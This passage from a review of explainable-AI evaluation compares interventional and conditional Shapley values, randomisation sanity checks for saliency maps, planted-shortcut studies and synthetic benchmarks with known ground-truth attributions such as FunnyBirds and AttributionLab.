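where X_rest follows its ordinary distribution, without conditioning on x_S. The equation holds whatever links the features in the world. To show what goes wrong with conditioning, Janzing and colleagues use the same case as model o, in which the ignored feature gets ¼. A non-zero conditional score therefore doesn't imply that the model depends on the feature.

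They support this with experiments on linear models, where they define a feature's correct score as its weight times its distance from the average. They report that interventional values match this standard better. But for a linear model that formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so by choosing it they assume the answer to the question in dispute.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available measurements, but conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such a score in a fairness audit could persuade people that a model is sensitive to a feature it does not use. They prefer to replace absent features with values from one fixed baseline, which gave the seven unused measurements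 scores of zero. However, they accept that this mixes real pixels with black ones when the input is an image.

Frye and colleagues answer with a fairness example of their own. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing it if its output changed when the entry for sex changed. The new network was as accurate as the old one and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. Other columns can indicate sex, such as one that lists a person as a husband, so a developer could use this technique to hide discrimination from an interventional audit.

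Another objection is that a network's output on impossible inputs means little. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from the census data, where interventional sampling can combine "never married" with "husband". *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional values, says that a model's output at implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

Frye and colleagues compared interventional and conditional values on generated data points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a model that detects unusual points, found all the outliers. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest scores. Interventional values were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level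 and in two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values were wrong far less often.

That standard concerns why a point is unusual in the data, but the forest could have detected the mismatch partly through the other fifteen features, in which case crediting them would not be an error. A second finding is stronger evidence of a problem. When Frye and colleagues kept only an outlier's ordinary features and spliced in the rest from other points, the forest's outputs looked very different from its outputs on real data, because the splicing itself had created outliers.

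The two fairness examples are compatible because they concern different questions. If an auditor wants to know whether changing the entry for sex alone would change a decision, the interventional score of zero is informative and a conditional score can mislead. If the auditor wants to know whether the decisions still follow information about sex, the conditional score is relevant. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes these questions by defining causal relevance separately from statistical association and usefulness for prediction.

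Work on Shapley values still often favours conditioning. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites the argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises the alternatives for overemphasising the model's algebra. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree when the features are independent. In that case, every combination of feature values is realistic.

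For testing attribution methods, however, the two-feature example supports intervention, because only inputs outside the collection distinguish model o from model b. A tester who uses those inputs has to accept some risk of artifacts.

### Errors in the filler

Conditional removal also depends on a distribution that testers usually have to estimate, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges. Taking it directly from the training data can fail badly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose values each occur only once in the data. Once one feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Counting nearby values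 as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a value must be to count.

Frye and colleagues tested how well a learned filler works by using the known features to estimate the model's output. They then calculated the mean squared difference between this estimate and the model's output on the full input. This error can't reach zero, because the known features don't determine the rest. The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no features, so they could calculate its lowest possible error directly.

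| Way of estimating v(S) | Drug survey | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Splicing in values from other inputs | 0.0634 | 0.0448 |
| Generative model fills the gaps | 0.0536 | 0.0257 |
| Separate network predicts the output | 0.0441 | 0.0121 |
| Lowest possible | 0.0436 | unknown |

On the survey, splicing's error exceeded the minimum by 0.0198 and the generative model's by 0.0100, so the generative model removed only about half of the avoidable error. The separate network came much closer to the minimum. But it learns to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs, so the tester runs this substitute instead of the original model.

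With photographs, the filler may influence the map more than the classifier does. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, criticize FIDO for this because its generator learned to complete images without reference to the classifier. They train a generator together with the classifier to produce the closest realistic image of another class, which they use as the baseline. For (1, 1) in the two-feature example, the only realistic image of the other class is (0, 0), so the butterfly and the leaf would still disappear together.

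A better filler can make the test less informative. Suppose the filler mistakenly paints bare soil instead of a leaf with probability ε. The average drop after removing the leaf is then ε for models b and o·b, and 0 for models o and max(o, b). The tester learns about the models only from the filler's mistakes, so a perfect filler would give a drop of 0 for all four models. Qin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with images, where a perfect filler would add information about the class to the gap.

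With a generator trained on a wider collection, in which some butterflies sit on soil, the tester could deliberately fill in soil. This would produce a believable photograph of (1, 0) without a black patch, and the result would separate o from b. The photograph would still be outside the classifier's training data, and the tester would need to know in advance to vary the leaf.

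## How can a wrong attribution map be told from a model that uses the wrong features?

A tester often learns which feature to vary from an attribution map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Without her knowledge, the network relies on a tag that the hospital adds to its images. She computes a map for one X-ray, and there are four possible cases:

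| | Map highlights the tag | Map highlights the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag | Map correct, shortcut exposed | Map wrong, shortcut hidden |
| Network uses the joint | Map wrong, false alarm | Map correct |

The engineer can see what the map highlights but not which features the model uses. If the map highlights the tag, she can't tell whether the model relies on the tag or the map is wrong. If it highlights the joint, she will probably trust it because it looks plausible, even if the model relies on the tag.

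### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, look for method error by keeping the image and changing the network. A map that explains a network should depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their model-randomisation test checks whether it does:

1. Compute the attribution map of the trained network for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
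3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original. One measure is the rank correlation of the pixels. Another is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the patterns in small patches and equals 1 for identical images.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the test to Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and to small networks with images of handwritten digits and clothing. It also randomizes the weights of single layers while leaving the other layers intact.

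Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation therefore failed the test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Binder, Weber and colleagues report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients pass the test when the signs are kept.

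The outline survives because integrated gradients, by definition, give zero to any pixel that equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the map of a white digit on a black background therefore has the shape of the digit for any network, so a surviving outline doesn't prove that the map is wrong.

Guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen using a network with a single layer that applies one 3-by-3-pixel filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, their states differ, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

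Another version of the test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and the maps from integrated gradients showed the digit's shape. An analyst could have mistaken these maps for those of a working network.

### What it means to pass

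A method can pass the weight-scrambling test and still be wrong about nearly every network. Suppose a hypothetical linear model scores an X-ray as 0.9 × tag + 0.1 × joint. Its gradient map is (0.9, 0.1), which shows that the model relies mainly on the tag, a shortcut. A faulty method that swaps the two scores returns (0.1, 0.9) and hides that reliance. It still passes, because its map changes exactly as much as the correct one when the weights are scrambled. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient.

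An accurate map can also stay almost the same when a random network replaces the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit too, and then the correct map for both networks highlights the digit. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses.

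To remove the confounding, they designed tasks for which a trained network should use different pixels than a random network does. In one task, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the ResNet-18 before fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

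Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the network, but the evidence is mostly example maps. Fine-tuning may also have changed the lower layers, so the maps could still be independent of the upper ones. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that, because plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test on the new tasks, it gives no reason to prefer either method and may be too weak to be useful.

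*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. The results depended on how the weights were randomised, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found no difference between two ways of drawing the random weights.

Binder and colleagues object to using the test to rank methods, because it rewards noise. For matching patches A and B of the old and new maps, SSIM contains the factor

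(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that drew fresh random noise for every network would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain why gradient maps pass so clearly.

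Their other objection is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the output of the intact lower layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the upper layers can't respond to that pixel whatever their weights, so an accurate map must still give it a score of zero. Strongly active channels also tend to keep dominating the output after the scrambling. They prove that if every channel in one group is at least ten times as active as every channel in another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

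When Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of one late layer in a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones, because skip connections carry signals past the randomised layer. An attribution map that changed completely after this would misrepresent the network, which had hardly changed.

They also report that guided backpropagation did much better than gradients in a deletion test with blurred patches, the opposite of its result under randomisation. This is weaker support because, as they admit, altering the images makes the deletion test imperfect too. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map.

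Researchers still use the test, and some compute a score from it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after the reset, so a method that produced new random noise each time would again score close to the maximum. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. It randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 for the SplitLRP method. A value this high means the layers that decide the class had almost no effect on the map's ranking, although some similarity is expected when all the lower layers are intact.

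### Planting a fault

Even a map that depends on the weights may not help a developer find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the weights and the test inputs, and checked whether the maps revealed them.

One study pasted every bird in its training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which showed that it had learned to rely on the background. The study then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that assigned all attribution to the background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) to the mask between 0.44 and 0.70, but squared SmoothGrad scored only 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075.

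All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. This mask weighted the background by the method's own map of the background without an animal, so a high score partly measures how similar two maps from the same method are. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the background.

Neither mask is certain to be the correct map. The network's 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that it can classify images from the background alone, but it may also use the animal when there is one. An accurate map would then attribute part of the prediction to the animal and receive a lower score as a result.

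In one test, researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled photograph with those from a network trained on the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps did not reveal the wrong labels. The maps may still have been accurate, because a network can learn to call one particular bird a dog from the same pixels that would otherwise identify it as a bird.

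When the weights of a VGG-16 were reset from the top layer down, changes to the upper layers did not alter the maps produced by guided backpropagation and several related methods, including some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

In a test of unfamiliar inputs, a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing. Its gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of 0.001. The two networks' maps look alike to a viewer, although they rank the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

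Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Map shown | Normal network | Network that uses the background | Network trained on wrong labels |
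|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps of the background network did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway. They were more decisive about the network trained on wrong labels, usually citing its wrong predictions rather than its maps. People can check the labels themselves when the subject is as familiar as dogs, so the study may underestimate how much they would use maps in a field they don't know.

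### When nobody has told the user about the shortcut

The same researchers' 2022 study examines the situation of the engineer with the knee X-rays, who, unlike the researchers in the background experiment, doesn't know where in the image to look. They trained networks to estimate the bone age category of a hand X-ray, grade arthritis in a knee X-ray and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

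Before computing any maps, they measured whether each network used the planted feature. For the tag and class j, the spurious score is

P[ prediction for x with the tag = j | prediction for x without the tag ≠ j ]

The score is the share of images that switch to class j when the tester adds the tag. A network counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three planted features and every class.

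With both kinds of network, they could measure false alarms. They computed maps of tagged images and used SSIM to compare them with a mask that assigns all attribution to the tag. They counted an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and above 0.75 as high. In the table, "uses" means a spurious network and "normal" means one that passed the check.

| Method | Hands, uses | Hands, normal | Knees, uses | Knees, normal | Dogs, uses | Dogs, normal |
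|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gaps between the two kinds of network are small. If the maps distinguished them, the "normal" columns would be close to zero. For gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps match the tag more closely than those of the network that relies on it. Guided backpropagation is the best method at finding a tag the network does use and among the worst for false alarms, as we would expect of a method that marks edges in any network.

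Some of the attribution on the tag might be accurate rather than method error. The spurious score counts only predictions that switch class, so a normal network could become much less confident when a tag appears and still pass the check.

*Feature salience - not task-informativeness - drives machine learning model explanations* (2026) reports the same problem after comparing networks trained on three kinds of data: images whose watermark predicts the label, images whose watermark is unrelated to it, and images without watermarks. On watermarked test images, the mark was highly visible in the maps of all five attribution methods, whichever data the network was trained on. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter applied to the image, which suggests that much of the highlighting came from the image itself, although a network trained without watermarks may still react to one.

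An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might also look only at X-rays without one. On hand X-rays of this kind, the SSIM between the spurious and normal networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not notice the problem from the maps. The lower values mean only weak similarity on their scale, so those maps did differ. But the engineer has no second network to compare hers with, and the maps of two normal networks with different random seeds might differ as much.

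*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods can help detect unknown shortcuts. But it also compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. An auditor usually can't obtain both kinds of network, although a researcher can train them.

The blurred background was the hardest to detect. No attribution method reliably indicated it, even when the researchers knew it was there.

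They also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw only predictions, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as ones with a hospital tag.

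SmoothGrad maps made participants somewhat more cautious about a network that used the shortcut. The median rating with the maps was 3 out of 5, whether or not participants had been told about the shortcut, compared with 4 for predictions alone. Only the informed participants with TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2.

### Changing only the suspected feature

The spurious score comes from a paired-input check, which does not use a map. A tester takes an image, makes a copy that differs only in the suspected feature, and compares the network's outputs for the two. If adding a tag changes most predictions to one class, the network uses the tag, and a map that highlights only the joint is wrong.

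Comparing accuracy on marked and clean images can clearly reveal a shortcut without any attribution map. In a small experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network trained with a white square in the corner of automobile pictures was right on 98.0% of the marked test images and 63.0% of the clean ones. A network trained without the square scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively.

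On marked images, the highest point of the map fell on the square in 96% of cases for gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it still fell in the corner where the square would have been in 56% of cases for gradients and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook describes this as an advantage of Grad-CAM, since the map gives a warning even when the square is missing. But a developer who didn't know about the square would see a map highlighting an empty corner and might reasonably conclude that Grad-CAM was broken.

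A low spurious score is less conclusive than a high one because the tester only adds the feature. The model o·b from the two-feature example gives a positive answer only when both the leaf and the butterfly are present, so adding a leaf to a picture without a butterfly has no effect. The tester would also have to remove the leaf from pictures that contain one and fill the gap, which raises all the problems of fillers. A tag is easier to add than to remove, and since real X-rays carry tags, an added tag is less likely than a black patch to create a perturbation artifact.

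Comparing only accuracy can also miss weak shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras with a watermark in a growing share of the training images. With the watermark in 25% of the images, it changed accuracy by only 3.6%, but its average rank was already about 2.3 among twelve image segments. At 100%, the change in accuracy was 50% and the rank about 1.5. The paper describes the high rank at 25% as a sign of subtle reliance, but it might also be partly a false alarm, given how often maps highlight watermarks that a network ignores. Comparing the class probabilities for each pair of images, instead of the final labels, could help to decide.

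Recent work uses generative models to alter features that a tester can't simply paste in. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studies networks that diagnose fluid around the lungs and may rely on the view from which the X-ray was taken. If view and disease are also linked in the test set, a network that uses the view still gets high accuracy. Generating the same patient's X-ray from another view reveals this reliance without the need for an unbiased test set. Under the strongest bias, adding generated X-rays to the training data reduced the change rate, the paper's measure of reliance on the view, from 0.593 to 0.115.

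The paper acknowledges that this approach needs strong assumptions that real data probably violate. If the generator also alters signs of the disease when it changes the view, those signs may change the diagnosis, and the tester would wrongly blame a shortcut.

*RoentMod* (2025) also edits chest X-rays to look for shortcuts and presents this as more direct than inspecting attribution maps. One of its arguments is that maps can remain nearly identical after someone randomises the network's weights. That is true of guided backpropagation but not of gradients or Grad-CAM. A better reason to compare edited images is that the comparison measures the network's output and doesn't depend on any attribution method being right.

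But someone has to decide what to edit before making the edited copy. A map may suggest a feature, and the paired check can then confirm or reject it, as long as a person can recognise the feature. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which no highlighted region would obviously point to.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón et al., 2025) gives another example, networks that can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan although people can't see what gives it away. Its method, OSCAR, locates the regions linked to such an attribute by correlating rankings of image regions rather than by inspecting single maps. The auditor still has to name the attribute first. The rankings also come from attribution maps, so an attribution method that highlights edges in every network could mislead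 OSCAR too.

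## Can researchers build cases where the right attribution is known?

Researchers who build the data or the network decide which features can matter, so they can compare an attribution map with an answer they already know. How certain that answer is depends on whether they control the labels, the connections inside the network, its weights, or how parts of an image are removed.

### Making one feature necessary

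Planting a shortcut in the training data does not guarantee that a network relies on it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested this with Adebayo and colleagues' pictures of dogs on bamboo and birds on sky. A network trained on these pictures reached high accuracy when shown only the animals, only the backgrounds or both, so a correct attribution map need not highlight only the background.

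Their own design makes the original features useless:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Change every image whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the others as they are.
3. Train a network on the result.

A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), or 50% when r = 0.5. Each network had to distinguish two bird species, and each pair of species had 200 test images. The chance of guessing at least 190 of the 200 images correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

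The measure is the share of attribution that falls in the region R where the change can appear:

Attr%(R) = (sum of |aᵢ| over the features in R) / (sum of |aᵢ| over all features)

With r = 0.5, the share should be close to 100%. R covers every place where a change could appear for any class, because a network can also use the absence of a mark. For example, if positive images have a mark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. A correct map then highlights the empty edge.

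Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, each on one of five changes: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, or a vertical stripe with either shifted colours or random pixels. Seventy percent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave the changed region close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values, did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A map with evenly spread scores would give it 40%. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

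Attention weights did worse in an experiment with beer reviews. The researchers assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

The correct answer is less certain when the labels keep some connection to the birds. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to derive that, if the network is perfect, the changed region should get at least 1.5 − r of the attribution. At r = 1, the species and the watermark always agree, and the watermark should get at least half. But a network that recognises the species and ignores the watermark is also perfect at r = 1, and a correct map of that network gives the watermark no credit. The derivation uses a conditional version of Shapley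 values, which can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

### Cutting connections inside the network

An attribution map is certainly wrong if it assigns attribution to a pixel that has no path to the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele build networks with such pixels. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, run each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, and give each one its own final layers, so the class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The test, called DiFull, measures the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph whose class is being scored, and attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 25%.

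An older test, GridPG, uses the same kind of grid but lets the whole grid influence every class score. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in which covering parts of one dog changes the score for the other breed. Attributing one breed's score to the other dog could therefore be correct, although GridPG would count it as an error.

In DiFull, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so that the test can detect methods that highlight anything typical of that class. Grad-CAM, applied at its usual place, the final convolutional layer, highlighted both. It averages the gradients over the whole grid before combining the network's feature maps, so it can't distinguish the connected photograph from the unconnected one. Gradients and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly because the gradient for an unconnected pixel is exactly zero. On GridPG, however,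 their input-level maps placed positive attribution outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it.

Passing DiFull is weak evidence that an attribution method is accurate. Guided backpropagation passes, although its maps barely change when all the model's weights are random. A map that evenly shaded the whole of the correct photograph would get a perfect score, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge the attributions within that photograph.

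Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull is a real error, but it depends on the network having separate outputs for different places. In many ordinary networks, the last step averages the features over all positions and then applies a linear layer. The gradients at the final convolutional layer are then the same everywhere, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them.

### Setting the weights by hand

A network that recognises squares might use the whole square, its sides or only its corners, and perfect accuracy doesn't show which. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had round objects in the centre and near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, but when shown the objects separately, it recognised only those near the edge. The experiment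 gives little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the features a network uses can differ from those researchers planted.

Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the weights themselves. Their network receives patches of several colours on a dark grey background and has to name the most common patch colour. It starts by recognising exact whole numbers. ReLU, a standard network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the function

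G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. From this they build a detector for a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x))

For N = 5, the detector outputs 1 for the input 5 and 0 for the inputs 4 and 6. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the outputs of a colour's three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the pixels that match each colour, and this count is the colour's score.

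Each score is a sum, so a pixel's effect on it does not depend on the values of the other pixels. This design avoids the ambiguity of o·b and max(o, b), where one feature's effect depends on the other.

The researchers can also add a fault that appears only on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels respond to any colour outside the planned set and disturb the counts through random connections. The fault doesn't change how the network behaves on ordinary images, but it creates perturbation artifacts on altered ones.

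When the right attribution is known, researchers can check the tests themselves. The table shows how closely three tests' rankings of attribution methods matched the ranking based on the known attribution. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Sensitivity-N removes N random pixels and checks whether the change in output correlates with their total attribution.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
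|---|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without the fault | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three tests did worse when unfamiliar colours could disturb the output. Some of this drop may come from the maps, because methods such as occlusion also feed altered images to the network. Even without the fault, insertion reached only 0.42, so perturbation artifacts cannot be the only reason it disagrees with the known answer.

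Integrated gradients and occlusion were much more precise when their baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), instead of black, (0, 0, 0), although the two look almost the same.

Another result depends on which output a map explains. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave no negative attribution to pixels of rival colours, which Zhang and colleagues count as a limitation. But both methods usually explain the score before it is converted to a probability. In this network, that score is just the count of target pixels, so rival pixels don't affect it. They lower only the probability of the target colour, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

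### Training on missing parts

Researchers who set a network's weights by hand know the right attribution, but the network has not been trained on data. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead use trained networks and keep images with deleted parts similar to the training images. They generate pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw any bird without its beak, showing what was behind it instead of a black patch.

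The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the label gives each an equal probability. The researchers measure a part's importance by removing it and recording the change in the network's output. They then add up an attribution map's scores within each part and check whether these totals correlate with the measured changes.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which need not be true. Their own dataset shows how much this could matter. They drew the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations. Any combination has 21 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one part:

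3 beaks + 2 pairs of eyes + 3 pairs of feet + 8 tails + 5 pairs of wings = 21

The probability that none of these neighbours is among the other 49 species is about 67%, so for roughly two-thirds of the species, any four parts are enough to identify the bird. A network that fitted the labels perfectly would give a bird of one of these species the same probabilities whichever single part was missing, so every part would have an importance of zero, as both features do in max(o, b).

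Real networks don't fit the labels perfectly, and the class score before conversion to a probability can fall while the probability stays near 1. The measured importances can therefore be above zero, but they may partly reflect score changes that the task doesn't require.

The benchmark includes a separate check that handles redundancy better. It lists every set of parts sufficient to identify the species and compares the parts the map highlights with the best-matching set. A map that highlights one sufficient set would get a full score even if the network used another, so this check no longer establishes which parts the network used.

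### Silhouettes, time series and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds design to three other kinds of data in September 2026. For binary images, they turned the birds into silhouettes and kept 47 species that can be told apart without colour. For time series, they recorded the distance from a fixed centre to each point along a silhouette's outline, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. In both cases, they define a part's importance as the drop in the model's output when the part is removed.

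For tables, they used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

and the importance of a column is the fall in the model's output when its value drops by one step. Every altered row is still a valid row, so the test needs no filler.

The right attribution comes from the trained model's own outputs, so the model doesn't have to be accurate. This is an advantage over designs that infer what a network uses from its near-perfect accuracy. The time-series model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for the silhouette model and 0.98 for the tabular model.

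The nine methods include several that the other benchmarks don't cover. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, and LORE fits a decision tree to the model's outputs on similar inputs. The two versions of T-SHAP compute Shapley values for stretches of a time series. The table shows the average similarity between each method's scores and the known importances, where 1 is a perfect match.

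| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful. But a method can also score badly because it measures something different from the known answer. In the tables, lowering a value by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient. The known answer is therefore almost the same as a gradient map, so we would expect the gradient method's score of 0.980 from how that answer is defined.

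We can see the difference by treating the sum of sines itself as the model. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0.177. Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0028. So x₁ scores almost three times as high as x₂ under integrated gradients, but the one-step reduction is about 45 times as large for x₂ as for x₁. Both results are correct because integrated gradients measure the effect of moving from zero to the input, while the one-step test measures the effect of a small change at the input.

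The time series test may also favour methods that resemble the way its known answer was obtained. RISE, which masks stretches of the series and records the output, came closest to the known answer, which researchers also obtained by removing stretches. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that such methods suit time series because they directly estimate how masking a stretch changes the prediction. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although the known answer concerned whole parts of the bird.

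For the silhouettes, the similarity scores varied too much between images for the averages to show a clear winner, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the top three methods. The order reversed on another measure, based on whether highly scored pixels lie in the relevant regions. LIME had the lowest similarity but reached 0.932 on this measure, while gradients scored 0.500, no better than chance. LIME had the advantage of first dividing the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background.

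Redundant parts cause another problem because the similarity measure compares how two maps distribute importance. For max(o, b), the known answer is zero for both features, so there is no distribution to match.

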